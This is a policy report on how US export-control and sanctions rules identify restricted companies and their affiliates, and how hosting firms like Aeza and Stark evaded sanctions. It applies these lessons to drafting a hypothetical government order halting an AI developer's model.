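BIS had already concluded that it could not keep up by naming companies one at a time. In its 2025 rule, BIS explained that it had often issued new rules to add affiliates of listed parties, but those parties could then create more. Each new affiliate required another rule and more staff time. BIS intended the ownership test to reduce this "piecemeal regulatory activity", but has suspended it until January 10, 2027.

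### Addresses without names

BIS can list an address alone when it knows where a suspicious buyer operates but not the buyer's name, or when several listed companies use the same address. Exporters then need a licence for the specified items whenever a party using that address is the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user.

Addresses, like names, can be written in different ways, so BIS's *Address Screening* (2024) tells exporters to ignore small differences, such as "Queens Street East" for "Queens Road East" or a missing building name. If they can't confidently rule out a match, they should assume there is one. When a company has its own entry and also uses a listed address, the exporter must follow the stricter of the two requirements.

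Listing an address works well against a series of shell companies that share an office, because a new one is covered from its first order. But it also covers innocent tenants. They can apply for licences, and the owner or operator of the address can ask BIS to remove the entry, but both take time.

An address can be an unreliable way to identify a company. Megaspeed's parent, Swiftdata, moved its registered office to a building called Midview City in April 2026, but when reporters from *The Straits Times* visited in November, they found an interior design firm there. If BIS had listed that address without a company name, it would have restricted the design firm and might have missed Swiftdata.

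A halt order would have a similar problem if it relied on a developer's registered address, which may be an office with no connection to the computers running the model. The address of the data centre would be more useful, but other customers may have machines in the same building.

### The wrong Arrow

BIS can also restrict the wrong company. In autumn 2025 it listed a Chinese subsidiary of Arrow Electronics, a large American distributor of electronic components. It also recorded six names associated with Arrow as aliases of Arrow Electronics (Hong Kong) Co., Ltd. Despite its name, that company had no connection with the American distributor, according to Caixin's *美国暂停50%股权穿透监管规则一年 一家中国实体移出“实体清单* (2025).

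On November 10, BIS removed the Chinese subsidiary and the six aliases from the list but left the Hong Kong company on it. Arnold & Porter, which represented Arrow in the case, reported in *U.S. Department Of Commerce Officially Suspends Enforcement Of The Affiliates Rule* (2025) that the committee had reviewed additional information and found that the subsidiary and the aliases did not pose a significant risk. Caixin reported that BIS allowed Arrow to resume normal business ten days after it took action.

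That was quick for a system that needs a unanimous vote to correct an entry. Arrow also had a large law firm to argue its case, which a small reseller of AI models might not have. Even ten days could ruin such a reseller if a mistaken halt order cut off all its customers. A company registration number, like those in Rusal's OFAC entry, would make this kind of confusion less likely.

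## The BIS Affiliates Rule

BIS issued the Affiliates Rule on September 29, 2025, and it took effect the same day. Until then, the Entity List's restrictions had applied only to the parties it named. The rule extended them to any foreign company in which listed parties held 50 percent or more, even if BIS did not know the company existed. BIS suspended the rule six weeks later as part of a trade deal with China.

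### The strictest owner's terms

BIS adopted OFAC's method of calculating ownership, which adds together the stakes of several listed owners and also counts stakes held through a chain of companies.

Unlike most OFAC freezes, Entity List entries differ in the items they cover and in their licensing policies, so BIS had to decide which terms would apply to a company with several listed owners. It chose the strictest. In an example from BIS, an exporter needs a licence to send Company A anything under American export control, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Company B's entry covers fewer items, and BIS reviews applications case by case. If A owns 35 percent of Company C and B owns 15 percent, A's terms apply to C, and they would still apply if the two stakes were reversed.

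BIS applied the same test to its list of military end users and to people blocked under certain OFAC programmes, and stakes held by owners on different lists could be added together. A halt order would need a rule like BIS's for deciding which restriction applies to a subsidiary shared by two developers, if one were barred from training models and the other from selling them.

### Red Flag 29

The rule added a twenty-ninth red flag to BIS's list of warning signs for exporters to resolve before shipping. An exporter who knew that a foreign party to a deal had a listed owner had to find out how large the owner's stake was. If the exporter could not, it needed a licence on the terms that governed exports to the owner, unless an exception applied. The application had to describe the exporter's checks and explain why they had failed. If BIS then found that the stake was below 50 percent, it would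 return the application and say that no licence was necessary.

Liability was strict, so an exporter that shipped to a covered company without a licence broke the rule even if it did not know the company had a listed owner, though its ignorance could affect the penalty.

BIS did not automatically require a licence when listed companies owned less than 50 percent of a firm, but it required extra checks if they held a significant minority stake or shared directors with the firm. It also advised caution with the parents of listed companies, although the restrictions did not extend to them.

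Red Flag 29 is probably the most useful part of the rule for a halt order. Suppose a cloud host learns that Alder AI owns shares in a new customer but can't see the share register. Under wording like this, the host could not go ahead just because it didn't know the size of the stake. Hiding the stake would then count against the customer, though it might help under a bare 50 percent test.

### Where BIS departed from OFAC

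| Point | OFAC's 50 Percent Rule | BIS's Affiliates Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 50 percent or more, direct or indirect, adding owners together | The same |
| Reasoning | A blocked owner has an interest in the company's property | The company might pass goods to its listed owner |
| Effect | A freeze and a ban on dealings | A licence requirement on the strictest owner's terms |
| Where the company is | Anywhere | Outside the United States only |
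| Challenge by an unnamed company | OFAC's removal procedure is for listed names, as Kuncha Kerimova complained | It could ask for an exclusion in its owner's entry |

The right to request an exclusion improves on OFAC's approach, though the End-User Review Committee would have to agree unanimously. A company could also get an exclusion without any sale of shares, by persuading the committee that it posed no significant risk of diverting goods to its owner.

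Because the BIS rule covers only foreign companies, an order that copied its wording would have a serious gap when used against an American developer. Alder AI could move Finch to a new subsidiary in Delaware, and the order would not cover the subsidiary.

The rule also excluded companies whose only link to the list was an owner at a listed address. Such addresses often belong to firms that provide registered offices for many clients, and BIS accepted that a client's subsidiary elsewhere might not pose the same risk. The rule did not cover denial orders, which have their own procedure for adding related persons.

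### BIS's reasons and the number of companies covered

BIS said in *Department of Commerce Expands Entity List to Cover Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) that it was closing "a significant loophole". It wanted to avoid repeated listings and to stop listed companies from using new affiliates to deceive exporters. Shortly before the rule came out, Matt Axelrod, a former head of export enforcement at BIS, said in a webinar that the lack of such a rule frustrated enforcement staff, according to the research firm Kharon (2025).

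Nobody has published an exact count of the companies covered. Before the rule, Kharon estimated that there were thousands of subsidiaries in nearly 100 jurisdictions, compared with 3,396 parties on the list. Some of those subsidiaries were in the United States, and the final rule exempted them.

WireScreen (2025), which researches Chinese companies, gave the most specific figure. Using its ownership records as of October 18, 2025, it counted more than 20,000 affected Chinese entities, over fifteen times the roughly 1,300 China-related parties already listed, but this total includes companies that had closed or lost their registration. WireScreen also found that only about a third of listed companies had any active subsidiary above the threshold.

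Sayari's *BIS50* (2025) put the worldwide number at "tens of thousands" without explaining the estimate, and later in the document referred only to "thousands". All three firms sell ownership research to companies that have to comply with the rule, so they had a commercial reason to stress its reach.

BIS expected only 245 more licence applications a year and 35 requests for exclusion. The two sets of numbers are compatible if most affiliates never buy American goods, or if exporters drop a customer when they expect BIS to refuse a licence. But the number of companies covered is probably a poor measure of how much trade the rule would have stopped.

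### Objections to the ownership test

Exporters' lawyers objected most to the work the rule required. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Adopts 50% ‘Affiliates’ Rule Across Entity List* called the new duties to investigate customers' ownership "eye-popping". BIS conceded that these checks could take longer than searching a list, and that the government's combined screening list would no longer name every restricted party. But it said exporters should already be tracing ownership to comply with OFAC's rule.

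That answer is reasonable for a large bank or manufacturer, but less so for a small exporter that has never had a customer linked to a sanctioned person. Experience also doesn't help if the records are missing. BIS acknowledged that ownership structures are opaque in some countries and that accurate data can be hard to get.

An example from Sayari shows that finding a listed owner can depend on a foreign register. The English version of the website of Latamfiberhome, a cable company in Ecuador, gives no sign of foreign ownership. But Ecuadorian company records show that Fiberhome, a Chinese company on the Entity List since 2020, owns 51 percent of it. A local company, Telconet, owns the other 49 percent.

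As with OFAC's rule, a small sale of shares could take a subsidiary outside the BIS rule. If Fiberhome sold two percentage points to Telconet, the rule would no longer cover Latamfiberhome automatically, though BIS could still list it by name. BIS also invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower. There seems to be no published case of a listed company reducing its stake to 49 percent because of the rule, but companies had only six weeks to do so.

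### Nexperia and Wingtech

The best-known dispute connected with the rule involved Nexperia, a company based in Nijmegen, the Netherlands, that makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. Its parent is the Chinese company Wingtech. Three governments and a Dutch court took action within a few months.

| Date | Who acted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2, 2024 | United States | BIS listed Wingtech but not Nexperia |
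| September 29, 2025 | United States | The Affiliates Rule took effect |
| September 30, 2025 | Dutch minister | He took the power to block harmful decisions at Nexperia for up to a year |
| October 2025 | Dutch court | It suspended the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator |
| October 2025 | China | It restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites |
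| November 7, 2025 | China | News broke that it was allowing exports again |
| November 10, 2025 | United States | BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule |
| November 19, 2025 | Dutch minister | He suspended his order, but the court's measures stayed in place |

The threat of American restrictions mattered inside Nexperia. *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (Morgan Lewis, 2025) says US officials reportedly told the Dutch government by June 2025 that Nexperia needed a new chief executive and more separation from Wingtech to escape American controls. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) says Zhang resisted changes that would have shielded the company. These demands concerned control, although the rule tested ownership. Replacing Zhang would not have reduced Wingtech's stake, so Nexperia would still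 have needed an exclusion.

The minister gave a different reason for his order in a letter to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). He said that Zhang had been improperly moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to a foreign company that Zhang owned. He also said that he had neither taken instructions from another country nor consulted one. The order came a day after the American rule, but the ministry had been discussing economic security with Nexperia since late 2023.

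Morgan Lewis attributed Zhang's suspension to the minister's order. The Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025* (2025) says instead that the court suspended Zhang independently, after some of Nexperia's directors brought a case. They did so the day after the order, and the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs joined the proceedings on the state's behalf to explain the order.

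In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered a full investigation. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* reports signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy without internal consultation "under the threat of upcoming sanctions", and that Nexperia had stopped keeping its agreements with the ministry. It adds that the minister's order played no part in the ruling. The rule therefore seems to have worsened a struggle over who ran Nexperia, but it doesn't fully explain the Dutch response.

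The Affiliates Rule explains even less of the chip shortage. China blocked the exports in retaliation for the Dutch order, and production lines in the European car industry stalled for several weeks, as DutchNews.nl (2026) reported. Morgan Lewis noted that the American restrictions would apply to Nexperia only after a short transition period, and BIS suspended the rule before that period ended. The temporary licence that allowed the transition was narrow, so some American supplies to Nexperia's Chinese sites may have needed a licence sooner. But the shortage was of chips exported from China, and the American rule did not restrict those exports.

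An AI halt order that covered foreign subsidiaries could set off a similar chain of events. Suppose the United States named a Chinese developer whose Dutch subsidiary ran data centres for European hospitals. The Dutch government might take control of the subsidiary to protect the hospitals, and China might then cut off the subsidiary's supply of spare parts. A better ownership test can't prevent this, but the drafter could at least consult the other governments first.

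### The suspension and its extension

The suspension came out of trade talks. In exchange, China agreed to suspend its new worldwide export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The Treasury Secretary announced the suspension in a television interview on October 30, and a White House fact sheet followed on November 1 (ArentFox Schiff, 2025). BIS, the agency that wrote the rule, had not yet announced anything.

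BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) put the suspension into effect from November 10, with the rule to return automatically a year later. Freshfields' *BIS Suspends the Affiliates Rule* explains that the suspension was not limited to Chinese companies. A bargain with China therefore lifted the rule for unnamed affiliates of listed companies everywhere, including Russian ones, unless some other restriction applied to them.

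The rule did not take effect again as scheduled. ChinaTechNews.com's *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026) reported that the two governments had agreed in September 2026 to extend their truce by two months. In November BIS extended the suspension to January 10, 2027, to match the truce. The bureau gave no reason and said it had still not considered the public comments on the rule.

There is very little evidence about how well the rule worked, because it was in force for 42 days and a temporary licence softened it for some exporters throughout. Six weeks was too short to see whether listed companies would restructure to avoid the rule, or whether BIS would catch them. By comparison, OFAC's penalty against GVA Capital came seven years after Kerimov's designation. The suspension isn't evidence that the rule failed, either, since BIS never said that it had.

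The episode does show that a government can trade away a naming rule for reasons unrelated to how well it works. The same can happen to lists of individual names. On the day the American extension took effect, China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 named American entities, as Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported. To protect a halt order from this, a legislature could require the agency to find that the danger had passed before lifting the order.

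The suspension lifted restrictions on companies covered only through their owners, but companies that BIS had listed by name stayed restricted. This is another reason for a halt order to pair an ownership test with a list of names, since the order would still bind the named companies if the government suspended the test.

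## The November 2026 rule on remote access to AI chips

On November 19, 2026, BIS put into effect a rule on advanced AI chips that depends on who will use the chips and on where that user, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters. The rule doesn't require a list of names or a calculation of shareholdings. BIS had extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule ten days earlier.

The new rule closes a gap between buying chips and renting them. BIS already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China or their subsidiaries abroad. But according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. So a Chinese developer could rent the same chips from a foreign data centre. Representative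 John Moolenaar, chairman of the Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years.

### When a supplier needs a licence

Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if three conditions are met:

- The goods are advanced AI chips, computers that contain them, or related software and technology.
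- The supplier knows that they are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide "direct or indirect access" to a significant amount of computing power.
- The power is "to or for" a company that has its headquarters in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent does. China, including Hong Kong, is one of those countries.

BIS decides these applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial that applies to Megaspeed.

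Chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories must also investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those countries. These checks go further than the licence requirement. For example, they should reveal a Chinese investor's 20 percent stake in a customer, even though that stake alone would not give the customer a Chinese parent.

The export regulations define "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer it when a supplier deliberately avoids finding out. This standard is still easier on suppliers than the Affiliates Rule, which an exporter could break without knowing that its customer had a listed owner.

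The rule continues to apply after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents most of them to a Chinese developer, the owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that this is true even if whoever has the chips took no part in the original purchase. The rule also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Export rules often exempt foreign products with only a small share of American content, but this one does not.

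Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they keep supplying them without one, they "face future export restrictions". That threat matters less to a host that already has all the chips it needs than to one that plans to expand. A halt order would need a stronger penalty, because a model can keep running on chips that are already installed.

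### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or fewer of a newer chip. This is low compared with the tens of thousands of chips that developers use to train their most advanced models.

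An operator can't avoid the threshold just by spreading the chips over several buildings. Morrison Foerster says the rule adds together "linked data centers", which are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether to separate the computing that serves customers from the restricted countries. An operator might do this to make compliance easier, but the separation could also keep each site below the threshold.

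TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how long a customer has them, so a customer with 800 H100s for a week would exceed the threshold but one with 700 for a year would not.

The threshold's effect also depends on whether power supplied to different customers is added together. In its explanation of the rule, BIS refers in one place to power for "an entity" and in another to power for "companies". Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but not separately. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and how power is added up to be key subjects of public comments, which are due by January 19, 2027.

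A threshold like this suits a rule about training better than an order to stop running a model. Alder AI could serve a modest number of customers with Finch on far fewer than 760 chips. It could also divide a larger service among unconnected hosts, because each copy of the model works on its own. Dividing a training run this way is much harder. An order to stop running Finch should probably have no minimum.

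### Megaspeed and Alibaba

In the Megaspeed case, Alibaba reportedly used Nvidia chips through several other companies. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that Megaspeed's subsidiary Speedmatrix operated the chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian company YTL. Speedmatrix's financial arrangement was with Apex, Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary.

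An order that named only Megaspeed would have left Apex and Alibaba free to find another operator. The new rule applies regardless of which companies are in between. Because Alibaba has its headquarters in China, a supplier would need a licence to send chips to the site if it knew of the arrangement and Alibaba's share of the computing power was above the threshold.

The threshold is probably easy to exceed. Bloomberg estimated that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. Even at $100,000 a chip, that would be 46,000 chips, or about sixty times the number of H100s the threshold allows.

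Suppliers' limited knowledge is the harder problem. In May 2025, US investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). During the on-site check the next month, American and Singaporean officials interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. Liang reported that both countries' investigations were still open in November 2026. An ordinary chip distributor cannot demand anyone's records, so it is unlikely to find out more than the investigators did before a shipment is due.

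The Nvidia scandal may explain the rule's timing better than its content. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, over his relationship with Alice Huang. But Wiley describes the rule as "long-awaited", and Morrison Foerster says people had generally anticipated some of its provisions.

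BIS said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen with a BIS rule.

BIS listed Megaspeed and the other six companies four days after the rule took effect. The two measures complement each other. The listing covers every item under American export control, in any quantity, but only for those seven companies. Whoever takes over Megaspeed's customers is still subject to the rule, though it covers only advanced chips and related items.

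The entity listing and the chip rule differ in what a company can dispute. *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Alibaba said it would fight Apex's listing. Alibaba can try to persuade the End-User Review Committee that Apex poses no risk of diverting chips. It can't use that argument against the chip rule, which applies to Apex because of where its parent is, regardless of what Apex has done. The rule therefore also restricts many companies that nobody suspects of wrongdoing, and their only remedy is to have a supplier apply for a licence.

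### The exception for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to suggest products or posts. BIS says it exempted these systems because they do not pose the same threat to national security.

The exception depends on what the chips are used for, which a host may find hard to check. Alibaba runs online shops and also develops AI models. If it rented 5,000 chips to recommend products, it could later use some of them to train a language model. The host would need to monitor the work or rely on a promise in the contract.

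Many halt orders would need exceptions. For instance, the government might let Alder AI keep running Finch for hospitals while they moved to another model. An exception for named customers on named servers would be easier to enforce than one for "medical uses", because the host could check a list of accounts without reading anyone's data.

### Headquarters and ultimate parents

An ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. The chip rule's ultimate-parent test comes from the existing controls on selling chips. A supplier traces ownership upwards from the customer, whereas under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule ownership is traced downwards from a blocked owner.

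This difference matters for sister companies such as Alder AI and Alder Compute, which have the same ultimate parent. The 50 Percent Rule would not connect them, but an order covering "Alder AI and any company with the same ultimate parent" would bind both. The reference to an ultimate parent is probably the rule's most useful wording for a halt order. The reference to a country would not help single out an American developer, because an order based on headquarters in the United States would cover every company headquartered there.

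"Headquarters" also has to mean more than the place of registration. SenseTime's parent, for example, was registered in the Cayman Islands. If registration were the test, the rule would still cover the group's companies registered in China, but it would miss a subsidiary registered in Singapore. A test based on where senior managers work would be harder to evade with paperwork, but managers can move, and some companies have them in several countries.

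A chain of ownership may also end with a person. If a businesswoman in Shanghai directly owned a developer based in Singapore, the developer would have no parent company. A joint venture owned equally by a Chinese company and a Singaporean one has two chains. The 50 Percent Rule already covers the joint venture, because a 50 percent stake is enough. A drafter who uses "ultimate parent" should specify what happens when a developer has two equal owners or is owned by an individual.

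The table applies the rule to some likely moves by a Chinese developer. In every row except the last, the developer is assumed to get more computing power from a single data centre than the threshold allows.

| Move | Does the rule on remote access apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It rents chips through a new subsidiary in Singapore | Yes | The ultimate parent is still in China |
| It pays an unrelated broker to rent the chips | Yes, if the supplier knows | The computing power is "for" the developer |
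| It becomes a customer after the data centre has received its chips | Yes | The change of use needs a licence |
| It moves its headquarters to Singapore and has no parent elsewhere | Probably not | No company in the chain has headquarters in a restricted country |
| Its Chinese founder takes direct ownership of its business in Singapore | Probably not | The founder is not a parent company |
| It rents 500 H100s from each of four unconnected hosts | Probably not | Each data centre stays below the threshold |

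Moving a headquarters takes more effort than registering a subsidiary, at least if the managers actually have to relocate. The rule therefore makes evasion harder even where it does not prevent it.

### Five countries and the exemption for American groups

The second part of the rule makes up for some of these gaps. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, all of which BIS considers to have "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

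A chip shipment can now require a licence because of its destination, whoever the customers are. Megaspeed and its parent, Swiftdata, were both Singapore companies, so a supplier that knew nothing about their customers could have concluded that the test for remote access did not apply. That supplier would now need a licence anyway, because the chips were going to Singapore or Malaysia.

The requirement does not apply if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and BIS gets monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Johor without a licence for the destination. The exemption covers only this second part of the rule, so a supplier would still need a licence if it knew the company would rent a significant share of those chips to a Chinese developer.

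In an order against an American developer, the same exemption would protect the target. A Singapore subsidiary of Alder AI would qualify because its parent is American. A drafter who borrowed this part of the rule would have to remove the exemption, or at least deny it to the developer's corporate group.

BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status under American export controls, and said it might add foreign companies involved in the evasion to the Entity List. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reported the Malaysian government's advice, which came only a day after BIS filed the Megaspeed listing. The threats may partly explain that speed. A government that issued a halt order would have less influence abroad if it had nothing comparable to withhold.

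### The 2024 proposal to identify cloud customers

The November rule tells data centres to investigate their customers. An earlier proposal went into much more detail about how to do it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024), published in January of that year, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. ("KYC" stands for "know your customer", a term from banking.)

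Before opening an account, a provider would have had to collect:

- the customer's name, including any other names it did business under
- its address, the country whose law it was organised under, and the places where it would use the service
- its means of payment, email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which it used or managed the account, with dates and times
- the names of its beneficial owners

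A beneficial owner was any individual who exercised "substantial control" over the customer or who owned or controlled at least 25 percent of it. This definition would cover the businesswoman in Shanghai who owns her company directly. Because it would also cover an engineer who controlled a customer without owning shares, it is a better guide to who is running a model than the ultimate-parent test.

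If a provider could not form a reasonable belief about who a customer was, it would have needed procedures for refusing, restricting or closing the account. Customers would have had to report new beneficial owners. The provider would have had to keep its records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers of American cloud services. The American provider had to make sure that each reseller had its own written programme for identifying customers. Otherwise a customer could have avoided the checks by opening an account with a reseller.

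But the proposal covered only services that an American owned or that operated in the United States. It would not have covered a Singapore company that bought its own chips and rented them out in Malaysia, whereas the November rule does, because its coverage depends on the chips. The proposal also would not have applied to an account whose customer and beneficial owners were all American, so a host would not have had to collect these details from Alder Compute.

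The proposal was still not in force in March 2025, more than a year after its publication. It was partly meant to carry out Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

The two measures would have complemented each other. A cloud host that received a halt order could use an ultimate-parent test to determine which customers to refuse. It would also need records to recognise those customers, and the 2024 proposal listed most of the useful ones. Payment details and internet addresses could be especially helpful, because a developer that forms a new company may keep using the same bank account and office network. The host would need to collect these records before the order arrived.

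### Licensing chips and regulating a service

Wiley says the November rule considerably narrows BIS's earlier position on cloud computing but does not entirely overturn it. BIS still regulates the supply and transfer of the chips, and uses the customer's identity to decide when a supplier needs a licence. Morrison Foerster says BIS made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Some operators may therefore face disputes over deals they had thought were lawful.

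In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would take a more direct approach by bringing remote access itself under the export control statute. Control over chip shipments is of little help in enforcing a halt order if the developer's host already has enough chips. With a power over remote access, the government could order the host to cut off the developer.

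## Hosting companies that reopened under new names after sanctions

If a government orders a host to cut off a developer, the host may reopen as a different company. This has happened with "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about their customers. The European Union sanctioned one of them, Stark Industries Solutions, in May 2025, and the United States sanctioned another, Aeza Group, that July. Researchers and officials say both businesses continued through other companies.

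These two cases are the closest observed parallels to cutting off a computing provider. They are a better guide to how a small, determined host would respond to an order than to how Amazon would, because both hosts had unusually little to lose. Aeza was based in St. Petersburg, and its customers included ransomware groups. A large cloud company has audited accounts, shareholders, and customers who would leave if it broke the law.

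Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) describes how newer bulletproof hosts took over as the older ones declined. A criminal who needs a server can rent one from almost any of them, but a customer who wants a particular AI model can get it only from someone who has the weights.

Researchers tracked both companies largely through public network records. Every machine on the public internet uses an IP address, and hosting companies hold these addresses in blocks. A hosting company that runs its own network also has an autonomous system number, which other networks use to route traffic to it. Regional registries, such as the RIPE NCC in Europe, record who holds each block and number.

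### Aeza and Hypercore

Aeza had about a year's warning that people were investigating it before OFAC listed it on July 1, 2025. In July 2024, the newsroom Correctiv and the Swedish non-profit Qurium reported that a pro-Russian influence operation was using its servers (The Hacker News, 2025).

The US Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* named Aeza Group, two Russian subsidiaries and a British company that leased IP addresses to criminals. It also named four managers, three of whom each owned 33 percent of Aeza Group. Under the 50 Percent Rule, the freeze therefore extended to any other company in which those three together held at least half the shares.

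Silent Push, a threat research firm, detected Aeza's infrastructure moving to a different network after the listing. AP's *New sanctions target Russian web hosting service over suspected ransomware operations* (2025) reports that on November 19, 141 days after the first listing, OFAC listed Hypercore, a British company that the Treasury described as a front for Aeza. Online.ua's *The US has adopted new sanctions* reports that OFAC also listed Datavice in Uzbekistan and Smart Digital Ideas in Serbia that day.

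Baker McKenzie's *US, UK and Australia Jointly Sanction Russian Cybercrime Service Providers* reports that Britain also sanctioned Hypercore, but the UK government notice of November 19 adds Aeza Group LLC to the sanctions list and does not mention Hypercore. If Aeza controlled Hypercore, the British freeze would have covered it automatically, which may explain the difference. Britain did not designate Aeza itself until November 19, the day the United States designated its successor, Hypercore.

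The EU had not listed Aeza when VSquare, an investigative news site, asked the European Commission about it, so a European supplier could lawfully keep serving Aeza unless some other rule applied. The Commission declined to comment. Qurium complained to VSquare that connectivity suppliers in Europe were keeping such hosts online, and that after each round of American sanctions the infrastructure moved to new legal entities "within days".

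The second American listing does not seem to have ended the business either. In September 2026, *Немецкий политик оказался владельцем сербской фирмы, помогавшей Aeza Group обходить санкции* (Antipov, 2026) reported that a German politician owned Smart Digital Ideas, which had served as an intermediate link for Aeza's IP addresses. The following month, Qurium published *AEZA infrastructure thrives despite sanctions*. According to the summary in *Семь бед — один ребрендинг* (Antipov, 2026), Qurium found that Aeza's infrastructure was running under new names and had grown from 6,400 addresses to 137,000 in four years. Most of those four years came before the first listing, so the figure doesn't show how much Aeza grew under sanctions.

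### Stark Industries

Two Moldovan brothers, Ivan and Iurie Neculiti, founded Stark in Britain in February 2022. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* (2025) explains that Stark was mainly a brand for their other company, PQ Hosting, so Stark's customers were in effect dealing with PQ Hosting.

Stark began to reorganise before the EU sanctioned it and both brothers on May 20, 2025. Recorded Future, a threat intelligence company, dated the first changes to April 10, when Stark's Russian infrastructure started moving to UFO Hosting, a Russian company less than two months old. On May 8, Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reported, from a leaked EU document, that the brothers were on a draft sanctions list. Five days later, a new organisation called PQ Hosting Plus appeared in the RIPE register, and by May 16 it held Stark's network number.

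On May 29 PQ Hosting announced that it no longer existed and had transferred all its assets and services to a new brand, THE.Hosting. The new website listed its legal entity as WorkTitans, a Dutch company whose site presented it as a recruitment firm. Stark's address blocks began moving to WorkTitans that day, and WorkTitans obtained its own network number on June 24.

In September, KrebsOnSecurity's *Bulletproof Host Stark Industries Evades EU Sanctions* (2025) pointed out that the EU had missed one of Stark's two main connections to the internet, the Dutch host MIRhosting. KrebsOnSecurity had identified MIRhosting in a profile of Stark a year before the sanctions. The 2025 article also found that the founder of WorkTitans had used a MIRhosting email address and that a Dutch website listed him as a contact for one of MIRhosting's offices.

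On May 18, 2026, Dutch financial crime investigators arrested the operator of MIRhosting and the owner of WorkTitans and seized more than 800 servers (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). They suspect the two men of making economic resources available to sanctioned parties. According to Willkie (2026), the investigators believe the Dutch company that received the infrastructure was a front.

MIRhosting's operator denies this. He told KrebsOnSecurity that WorkTitans took over the hardware and customers before the sanctions, and that the move was not meant to evade them. Recorded Future's dates are for address blocks, so they don't show when the hardware changed hands. The investigation was still open when The Next Web's *Dutch police seized 800 servers used by Russian hackers to attack Europe* covered MIRhosting's response.

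MIRhosting also said it had supplied WorkTitans only with space, power and a network connection, and had no access to the customer's data, according to The Record's *Dutch authorities arrest men suspected of providing infrastructure for Russian cyber operations* (2026). A data centre housing an AI developer's servers could give the same answer, and it might well be true. A halt order should therefore name the customer that the data centre must disconnect, and the duty to disconnect should not depend on whether the data centre knows what the machines are doing.

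In August 2025, Recorded Future called the EU sanctions "largely ineffective", which was a fair description of their effect on the servers at the time. But the listing gave Dutch investigators a sanctions offence to pursue. Similarly, a halt order that fails to stop a model in its first week could still give the government a case against whoever kept it running, although the case would not undo any serious harm the model did in the meantime.

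### Advance notice

The table counts days from each company's first listing.

| Event | Aeza | Stark |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | About a year before, in press reports | 12 days before, when the draft list leaked |
| First known transfer | After the listing | 40 days before |
| First listing | July 1, 2025 | May 20, 2025 |
| Announcement of a new brand | No date known | Day 9 |
| Next official action | Day 141, a second listing | Day 363, arrests and seizures |

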